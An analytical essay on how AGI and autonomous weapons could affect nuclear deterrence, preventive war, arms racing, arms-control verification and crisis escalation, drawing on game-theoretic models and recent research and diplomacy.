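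Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether AGI could disarm a major nuclear power. They note that nuclear weapons use fairly primitive technology, are not connected to networks that an enemy could hack directly, and are often on submarines hidden in a noisy ocean. If AGI could overcome these obstacles, they think a country that feared for its deterrent might give more people the authority to launch, automate retaliation, or threaten to set off a large stockpile on its own soil and ruin the climate for everyone. Missile defence could not stop that last threat, because the weapons would never leave the ground. All of these steps would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war, whichever country won the AGI race.

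If nuclear deterrence survives, Goldstein and Salib expect the winner of the AGI race to gain much less than global domination. It could still win more proxy wars, in which a nuclear power fights a rival's partner or supports one side of a foreign conflict, and so might start or join more of them. Nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over such limited stakes. They think a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

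### Why a false belief could start a war

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe about it and expect from it. A government that thinks a rival will soon be able to disarm it may attack first, even if the rival would never have succeeded. Such a preventive attack could target AI laboratories, data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, by means ranging from hacking to missiles.

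The leading state might also attack, to keep its advantage before others catch up. In either case, Mueller says, an attack would happen only if AI gave leaders a reason to consider force and deterrence then failed. He thinks the second condition deserves more attention, because deterrence usually works. Countries have always had plenty of enemies, but wars between them are rare, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. As a warning, he cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position was becoming hopeless.

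Geist and Lohn made a similar point in 2018 about systems for tracking nuclear launchers. Such a system can be destabilising if the other side merely believes it is effective. A nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works, possibly because the other side may still think it has time to act. In a crisis, a country that believed its launchers could be tracked would also need less suspicion of an attack before launching first looked better than waiting.

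*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which factors would push states toward such attacks. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes the dilemma this creates for government advisers. Telling leaders how much AI might change the world could help them prepare, but it could also give them a reason to attack.

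Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid overselling AGI's military potential. This advice is hard to follow when AI companies raise money by promising enormous changes, and it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's case for racing, because anyone who persuades Washington that a two-year lead would be decisive may also persuade Beijing.

China might not attack. Mueller suggests it might be content to follow closely behind the United States, steal or copy what it needs, and put AGI to better use. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues add that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United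 States was, after all, prepared to risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962.

### The commitment problem

Two rational states may fight a preventive war even if both would prefer a deal, because the state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it will honor one. It can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong enough, nothing makes it keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon explained it in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Robert Powell developed the explanation in 2006.

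Suppose two states have to divide something worth 1, such as the income from a disputed territory, in each of two periods. They can agree on a division or fight, and if they fight, the winner keeps everything from then on. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8, but in the second with probability only 0.1. War costs each side 0.2.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4. To prevent this, the rising state can offer it everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state could expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.3. The declining state can therefore expect at most 1.3 from peace, which is less than 1.4, so it fights.

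Both states could do better with a deal than with war. If they fight now, the rising state can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2. If it could commit to giving up all of the first period and half of the second, the declining state would get 1.5 and the rising state would keep 0.5. But in the second period the rising state could expect 0.7 by fighting, so it would want to break the agreement, and the declining state knows this in advance.

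Now suppose war costs each side 0.6.

| | War costs 0.2 each | War costs 0.6 each |
|---|---|---|
| What the declining state expects from fighting now | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| The most it can get in the first period of peace | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The most the rising state would concede later | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The most it can get in peace | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Result | War | Peace |

Higher war costs help keep the peace by making fighting now less attractive and by making the rising state's later concessions more believable, because it will want to avoid a war too. With these probabilities, peace is possible whenever war costs each side at least 0.25.

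Secure nuclear weapons keep war highly damaging to both sides. The worry is that AGI will eventually let the rising state disarm its rival, so that a later war would do the rising state almost no damage. Suppose a war now would still do 0.6 of damage to each side, but a later war would do only 0.05 to the rising state. The rising state could then expect 0.85 from a later war, so it would concede only 0.15. The declining state would get at most 1.15 in peace and 1.0 by fighting now. It should still wait, because its rival can retaliate today, but the advantage of waiting has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.15.

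The model also makes Mueller's point more precise. When the cost of war is 0.2, the declining state attacks if it believes its later chance of winning will be below 0.2. Even if the true chance is 0.7 and the state could get as much as 1.9 by keeping the peace, it will attack if it wrongly expects a chance of 0.1.

Slower change is safer. If the declining state's chance fell only from 0.8 to 0.5, the rising state would concede up to 0.7 later, and peace would be possible even at the lower cost of war. Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, expects this kind of change. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI will advance through many small, uneven steps, so there will be no single moment when one state can impose its will on everyone. If he is wrong about the speed, the risk of preventive war is much higher.

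Another remedy is to make the promise enforceable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes mechanisms in AI hardware that would let states prove they were complying with certain limits. One possible guarantee is that a country's AI development will not undermine any other country's nuclear deterrent, even if the overall balance of power changes. In the model, this would stop the rising state's war costs from falling. Such a rule would be hard to write for AI that does general research, because the same sensor research could help fishing fleets find fish or navies find submarines.

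### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states prevent the shift in power itself by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. States would have reason to carry out the threat because a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether the rival controlled it or nobody did.

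*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threatened attacks of increasing severity, with cyberattacks and corrupted AI models at the milder end and the destruction of data centres or chip supplies near the most severe end. Ideally, each government would restrain its own projects, so nobody would have to attack. The paper suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default. They would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and could stop it.

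Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make a similar case in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance, so the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. The proposal is meant to turn that urge into a more predictable form of deterrence.

In the model, sabotage is tempting because the attacker loses much less than it would in a war. If sabotage worked and the declining state kept its 0.8 chance of winning, the most that state could get in the second period of peace would rise from 0.3 to 1, so success could be worth up to 0.7. A cyberattack that lowered the state's payoff by 0.05 might be worthwhile even with only a one-in-five chance of working. That makes the threat believable, but states might also carry it out often. Mueller warns that when a state gives up very little by attacking,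 even a tiny chance of success may be enough to prompt an attack.

The threat of retaliation might not deter such attacks. Mueller notes that a state losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy a better one. To deter it, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than damage to its AI industry, which could lead to a wider war. The leading state might also be unable to prove who carried out a quiet cyberattack or act of sabotage.

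Secrecy is also a problem before any attack, because rivals can see a nuclear missile launch but may not see a software breakthrough. This is the central criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent smarter-than-human AI, notes that deterring superintelligence projects depends on rivals being able to detect a certain level of progress in time to stop it. Rivals that wait too long may find that the project has already succeeded, but if they act too early they may attack ordinary research.

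Mazarr, who had criticised MAIM in an earlier commentary with Mueller and Iskander Rehman, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also rush to finish a superintelligence and use it to block the attack, so the threat would encourage the race it was supposed to stop. He describes the likely result as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from attacking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to attack first.

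Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that mutual deterrence under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could slow both sides down, which they would welcome. Strong protection against hacking and sabotage would keep thieves and terrorists away from powerful models, but it would also leave missile strikes as the only way to enforce MAIM. They think this would be dangerously unstable.

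Mueller's framework shows why the solutions are hard to combine. A country can protect its AI projects, threaten to punish attackers, or reassure rivals that they need not attack. Protecting data centres conflicts with some forms of reassurance, which require leaving them open to attack. Offensive weapons that make threats of punishment believable can also look like preparations for a first strike. Defences against hacking and better ways to identify attackers create fewer conflicts, because they pose little threat to anyone who is not attacking.

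Mazarr would build on such measures. Under what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. They would also watch that development closely, and spread out and harden their own systems so that no sudden strike could succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, along with new defences against AI-enabled weapons, over trying to win the race or hold it back. The promises alone would be weak, since the commitment problem applies to them too. Survivable weapons and dispersed data centres would make them easier to believe, because a state would gain less by breaking them. This works only if the defences improve as quickly as the means of attack, which a country far behind in AI might not manage.

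## Arms racing, and whether agreements could restrain it

In an arms race, rival states build up their weapons unusually fast, each largely in response to the other. Modernisation can look similar, because armies are always replacing old equipment and usually have a particular rival in mind. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre borrows a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Defence spending has historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and Wallace reserved the term "arms race" for abnormal growth, above 10 per cent a year and sometimes as high as 25.

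Scharre concluded that military competition in AI did not qualify as an arms race. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon. He later told Rodriguez that AI made up only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and that the real contest was over which military could learn to use it.

Total American defence spending is now growing at close to Wallace's threshold. Congress authorised about $895 billion for fiscal 2025, and the bill before it for fiscal 2027 would authorise $1.15 trillion, a rise of about 13 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent after inflation. China's official defence budget grew by about 7 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, which is faster than normal but below the threshold. By this test, the United States may be racing but China is not. Little of the American increase is for robots, however. Even the Pentagon's very large request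 for its autonomous warfare group was less than 4 per cent of its total request.

The test could also miss a robot arms race, because an army can keep its budget flat and buy drones instead of tanks. If robot factories halved the price of a drone every year, a state could double its output every year without spending more. Counts of weapons and factories would then be a better guide than budgets.

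### Two games behind the same build-up

We can't tell what would stop an arms race just from seeing that two states are in one. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build a large robot army or hold back. In the tables below, A's result comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side builds whatever the other does:

| | B holds back | B builds |
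|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 4 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

Now suppose that being the only state with a robot army is worth 3 instead of 5. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare:

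| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *q*, holding back gives A 4*q* on average, and building gives it 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. So two governments that both want restraint, but are each only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back, will both build.

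The worse a state would fare if it alone held back, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back too. If the result were occupation, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, a government would have to be about 86 per cent sure. If good defences against drones raised the payoff to 1.5, it would only have to be more than one-third sure. Jammers and interceptors can therefore make restraint easier, even though they are weapons themselves.

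If a lead would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner claims, building alone is very valuable and the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma. If nuclear deterrence would survive, or if a hurried state might lose control of its own AI, building alone is worth less and the race is closer to a stag hunt, much like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in the race to superintelligence. Good information about the rival may be enough to stop the race in a stag hunt. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma also needs a penalty, because each state wants to cheat even when it trusts the other. The usual penalty is that the other side starts building again, which works only if it notices the cheating while it can still catch up.

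How one state responds when the other holds back is the best evidence of which game they are in. In 1906 Britain trimmed its battleship programme, partly to encourage Germany to do the same. Germany instead increased its programme from three large warships a year to four in 1908. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. The Soviet response looks like a stag hunt, although the country was also close to collapse.

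No state has yet tried this with robot armies. An offer of inspections that could expose a state's own cheating would be informative. Reasons to build that had nothing to do with its rival, such as the shortage of recruits that Hill and Gerras see in Russia and China, would be a bad sign. The two sides may also want different things. If one is known to prefer building whatever the other does, the other will build too, even if it would rather have held back.

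### Whether talk of a race starts one

If the game is a stag hunt, a government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing may start to race as well. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at the University of Cambridge, finds little evidence that China's government had committed itself to an all-out race to superintelligence. He argues that Americans who describe such a race give Beijing a reason to join one. In the second table, this would mean a lower *q*. In a true prisoner's dilemma, their claims would change nothing, because both sides would already be building.

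Other writers have also distrusted the phrase "arms race". CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* calls it mostly political rhetoric, which people use to get more spending, criticise whoever is in office or call for limits. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned that the story of an AI arms race was itself creating new risks.

Defenders of the race story can reply that China's ambitions are older than the story. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its white paper on intelligent warfare came out in 2019, years before *Situational Awareness*. Governments also watch budgets and weapons tests, so a change of tone in Washington would not reassure Beijing much while the Pentagon was asking for tens of billions of dollars for drones. Smaller wars may also add pressure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect them to speed up military AI competition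 because they show everyone which weapons work.

This reply is convincing about military competition in general, which would continue even if everyone stopped calling it a "race". It is weaker against Ó hÉigeartaigh's target, which is the idea of staking national survival on reaching superintelligence first. That goes much further than wanting to lead in AI or to have more drones.

In her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, Sarah Kreps argues against slowing the race. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. A faster and more open race might be safer, because governments would know better what to expect from one another. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that the speed itself is the danger. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and states that are racing hard have strong reasons to keep secrets.

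### Why autonomous forces are hard to limit

Arms-control treaties have mostly limited things that people can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

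Nobody has a comparable instrument for a drone's software. Researchers are developing methods to work out how AI models reach their decisions, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the software installed that day, which an army could replace overnight.

Weapons without crews can also be harder to recognise. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, note that crew compartments and life-support systems help observers identify warships and military aircraft. A crewless cargo ship could carry missile launchers and look like any other cargo ship. A network of crop-monitoring drones could, with small changes, scout for an army or attack. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time for such conversions from months to hours. That seems plausible for scouting,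 where only the software changes, but too short where workers have to fit a weapon to each machine.

A state that broke a treaty could therefore expand its forces very quickly. Suppose a treaty allowed each side 100,000 attack drones, and one side's civilian factories made 5 million drones a year. If that side had secretly prepared the designs and warheads, it could double its permitted force with about a week's production. Its rival would have to notice, decide how to respond and convert its own factories. If the cheater's industry were also doubling every month, even a short delay could leave the rival far behind. Limiting factories instead of drones would limit the civilian economy too.

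### The dead zone and the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, which contains technologies whose civilian and military versions look alike and which are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. To tell the versions apart, inspectors have to examine them closely, including their code and training data. Because the technology is so widely used, this reveals far more than the treaty covers, such as trade secrets and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A government may therefore prefer no agreement to one with inspections.

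Nuclear technology is easier to control than AI because it has a narrow range of uses. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Vaynman and Volpe would instead try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies still launched large liquid-fuelled rockets from open pads. Nobody did this to help arms control, but it let anyone tell missiles from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could create such differences on purpose. Military AI might have to carry a digital watermark, run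 on special chips or isolated networks, or explain its decisions in a form people can check.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies write and enforce these rules. They argue that the United States could not do it alone because Chinese companies have built competitive models despite American restrictions on chips. A pact between Washington and Beijing would leave out too many other capable countries and firms. Cartel members would audit one another's military AI and supply it only to allies who followed the rules. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that do not accept safeguards.

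Companies would join an agreement mainly for business reasons. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could put similar pressure on AI companies by refusing to buy from those that don't join.

A watermark identifies a system as military, but a state could cheat by leaving it off, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine supposedly civilian systems, and the dead zone makes states refuse such inspections. Vaynman and Volpe answer that rules adopted early make later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. They are probably right, but the cartel would still put no limit on numbers, so a state could build ten million drones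 as long as it marked them all.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel assumes that reaching AGI first would not allow a state to eliminate its rivals, that any secret lead would be short, and that cheating would not bring a large advantage. These assumptions are reasonable for today's drones, but they would fail for a force that doubled every month or two. The cartel is therefore least likely to hold in the scenarios where a robot army would matter most.

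### Checking the hardware

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe a tamper-resistant processor meant to allow inspection without revealing secrets. It would sit beside an AI chip, check what the chip is doing and report only whether the chip is following an agreed rule. On a drone, it might confirm that a person has to approve each attack and reveal nothing else about the software.

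Some versions would only report, and a state could switch the reporting off at any time. Its rivals would know that something had changed but could not prevent it. Others would enforce the rule by preventing the chip from running forbidden software, even during a war.

Each side would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the devices. One solution is to fit two processors, one from each side, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they test a fraction *p* and a cheat has altered *n* devices, their chance of testing at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The table assumes that they test one device in a thousand and always recognise an altered one.

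| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | More than 99% |

Sampling is more likely to catch cheating with robot armies than with some other dangers. One altered chip might be enough to steal a powerful AI model, but a cheating state would need many thousands of altered drones to change the result of a war. However, sampling covers only the devices that a state submits for testing, so it would miss drones from a secret factory.

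Aarne and Petrie call the use of these devices in weapons quite speculative. Someone would have to turn a phrase like "human control" into a rule that a processor can check. A state might also replace the processors with ordinary chips when war began. The scheme is designed for the most powerful AI chips, but many attack drones can run on much simpler ones. Putting the processors in civilian drones would not solve this, because a chip can hardly detect that it is steering a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying a parcel or a bomb.

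The size of a military force may be easier to check than its software. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could agree to keep their forces at roughly their present size, with no massive build-up of drones, and that rivals could verify this fairly well without special chips. They acknowledge that converted civilian drones would be a problem. The cap would also not limit hacking or better military planning, which might shift the balance of power without any new robots.

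### Promising not to use an advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the example of the United States to ask whether a state about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI could convince its rivals that it would not use the lead to destroy them. If it succeeded, its rivals would have less reason to attack preventively and perhaps less reason to race.

A promise is only convincing if an aggressive state would be unwilling to make it. Spending a lot of money to prove good intentions fails this test, because a state planning conquest would have even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would pay too. Staking a state's reputation on the promise is little better, since a state that dominated the world might not care what others thought of it. Patell and Guest see more potential in a deposit that the state would get back only if it kept its word.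 But the deposit would have to be worth more than an aggressive government expected to gain from world domination, and the next government might have different aims.

The state could instead try to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it. Rivals would have to believe that every known system had this limit and that no secret systems lacked it. Both would be very hard to prove. An AI with this limit might still do ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the limit.

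Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are uncertain, as they probably would be. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use that advantage to destroy their state. The combined chance of destruction is 10 per cent. Measures that halved the 40 per cent figure would reduce the combined chance to 5 per cent, which might be enough to make waiting look better than war.

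Karl Mueller warns in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that reputations change slowly, and that rivals believe actions over words when the two conflict. A country that bought thousands of short-range interceptors and few machines that could cross a sea would therefore be more reassuring than one that bought many of both and promised restraint.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026. On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference in Geneva ended without one or a decision to negotiate one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Government experts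 will draft it, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide whether it is legally binding only after the drafting is finished.

The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

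Magnus Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By his account, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while accepting that others would focus on what it lacked. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

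Supporters of a treaty could now go to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted in favor but opposed a similar resolution in 2025. Such resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

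No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons might likewise fail to attract the countries most likely to build robot armies. Some members might also leave if they felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia. Scharre told Rodriguez that he considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because militaries expect them to be so useful.

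### Pledges of human control

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia has not made a comparable public pledge. None of these statements provides for inspections, but they may last because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without their approval. Even under these commitments, a president might have only a few minutes to make the final decision, with only an AI system's warning to go on.

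Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

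Without a text, nobody can say what "involved" means. An officer who sends out ten thousand autonomous drones with one order is arguably involved in everything they do. The leaders announced no limit on the number of weapons and no way for either country to check on the other. After a summit in September, the United States had already announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. These could help the two governments negotiate a firmer agreement, but they do not restrict what either can build.

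### What could bind an AGI-built force

None of the existing agreements would stop a state from building a robot army. The nuclear pledges are worth keeping, but they apply to different weapons. Any rules agreed in Geneva would probably cover how weapons select and attack targets, but not AI-run research or robot factories. Even a strict rule that a person must approve every attack would allow a state to own a billion robots. The rule would limit how fast the robots could fight, unless the state dropped it when a war began.

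A limit on the size of a robot army would be more useful than a limit on its autonomy, because size is hard to hide. The software that makes a drone autonomous is invisible from outside, but an industrial explosion needs mines, power stations and many new factories, which satellites can detect. But the same factories would also make people richer, and a government is unlikely to give up years of extraordinary economic growth to reassure a rival.

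States might have more success limiting the parts of a robot army that have few civilian uses. A drone needs a warhead to destroy a tank, and armies already struggle to get enough explosives. A limit on warheads and military explosives would leave factories free to make delivery drones and household robots. A state could still get around it by hiding a stockpile or arming its robots with rifles, but inspectors would at least be looking for something they could recognise. The hardware checks that Aarne and Petrie propose could be added later if they prove to work.

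The timing of a deal may matter as much as its terms. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to offer only a narrow promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. States that are behind would want an agreement that preserves the balance of power, and they would do better to demand it early, while they still have the military and economic strength to bargain. The Geneva experts have until 2028 just to produce a draft. If robot factories began to multiply before then, the leading state would have much less reason to accept limits.

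## How autonomous forces could escalate a crisis

Two states with large autonomous forces could end up in a war that neither government wanted, even if every machine followed its orders. Researchers call this inadvertent escalation and describe four main ways it could happen. Machines might react to one another before leaders can intervene, or might miss signals of restraint. Leaders might use force more readily because no soldiers' lives are at risk. A government might also act on a false nuclear warning from its own software.

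### Machines that react before leaders can

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines a talk in which Horowitz drew on military history to ask how autonomous weapons would affect deterrence and crises. Fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory, but NTI's *Risky Business* reports that he warned it can also bring a quicker defeat. A government that could lose its fleet in minutes has less reason to wait to see what the other side does.

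*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how two states' swarms, deployed close to each other during a severe political crisis, could start a battle by mistake. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to judge whether a flash or a sudden movement is an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a malfunctioning drone's swerve for an attack, and fire. The other would then detect a real attack and fire back. Engineers cannot test this interaction in advance, since neither state will share its software with the other.

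Altmann and Sauer's civilian example is a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. One seller's program priced the book just below a rival's copy, while the rival's program charged about 27 per cent more than the first seller. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent every round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after about 52 rounds. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

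In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down steeply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market was enough for prices to start recovering. Writers on military AI often warn of a similar "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the common worries about the technology.

Fighting between autonomous forces would be harder to stop and reverse than a market crash. A stock exchange can halt all its traders at once, but nobody has that authority over two hostile states. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most extreme trades afterwards, while an attack that sinks a ship can't be undone.

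In another way, war looks safer than automated trading, because weapons have to travel. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a second, while a drone flying at 150 km/h needs 24 minutes to cross 60 kilometres of water. Drones also run out of ammunition, so a battle between two swarms might end in a few minutes and leave both governments time to decide what to do next.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) acknowledges that few major wars have started by accident. Perhaps its best example of accidental escalation is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when American sailors in bad weather mistook false radar returns for a Vietnamese torpedo boat attack. The United States then became much more deeply involved in the Vietnam War. But the defence secretary appears to have misled Congress about the incident, so even this escalation was partly a choice.

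CNAS thinks the danger of escalation is growing between the United States and China, because missile warfare at sea favours whoever attacks first. Suppose a fleet of eight ships faces a fleet of ten, and each ship's missiles disable three-quarters of an enemy ship on average. If both fleets fire at once, the larger one keeps four ships and the smaller one keeps almost none. If the smaller fleet fires first, by surprise, it reduces the larger one to four ships while it still has all eight of its own. An admiral who knows this will find it hard to wait for confirmation that an attack is real.

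Cold War governments usually had more time to make decisions. Kempkey and colleagues say that period's proxy wars stayed contained partly because the superpowers communicated directly and had hours to decide. If the important decisions are made within a minute, governments won't have those hours, and direct communication won't help much.

### Signals that machines miss

Armed forces can signal restraint through actions such as turning a ship away or keeping troops in barracks. The signal works only if the rival sees the action and understands that it was deliberate. With autonomous forces, either condition can fail. If a drone does not fire, the rival can't tell whether an officer ordered it to hold back or its software failed to recognise the target. If a drone's software can't recognise a warning shot, it may treat one as an attack that missed.

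*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, as a government might put its missiles on alert. The machines' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

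The players' signal would also be hard to read in a real crisis because, as CNAS notes, a rival can't readily check whether a person is controlling a drone. A state could bluff by announcing that its drones were now fully autonomous. If it later put people back in control to ease the crisis, the other side would have no evidence of the change except the state's own statement.

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile system misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot's crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Britain and the United States were allies, so they investigated the mistake together. Between rivals in a crisis, the same mistake could easily look like a deliberate attack.

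People misread each other and take foolish risks too. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot flew too close to an American surveillance plane and collided with it. The pilot died, and China detained the American crew. A drone programmed to keep a minimum distance would not have flown that close to show off. Altmann and Sauer report that advocates of autonomous weapons also argue that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation can wait before it returns fire.

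That is a real advantage, but a military has to program its autonomous forces to wait, and admirals who believe the first salvo decides the battle may not want to.

### Force that puts no soldiers at risk

Leaders, especially in democracies, lose political support when soldiers die. Uncrewed weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, so leaders may send forces into places they would otherwise have avoided, and the two sides' forces then meet more often. Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, said that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" abroad. Altmann and Sauer say that swarms may also be cheap and hard to defend against. They think this combination gives a state a strong incentive to attack first.

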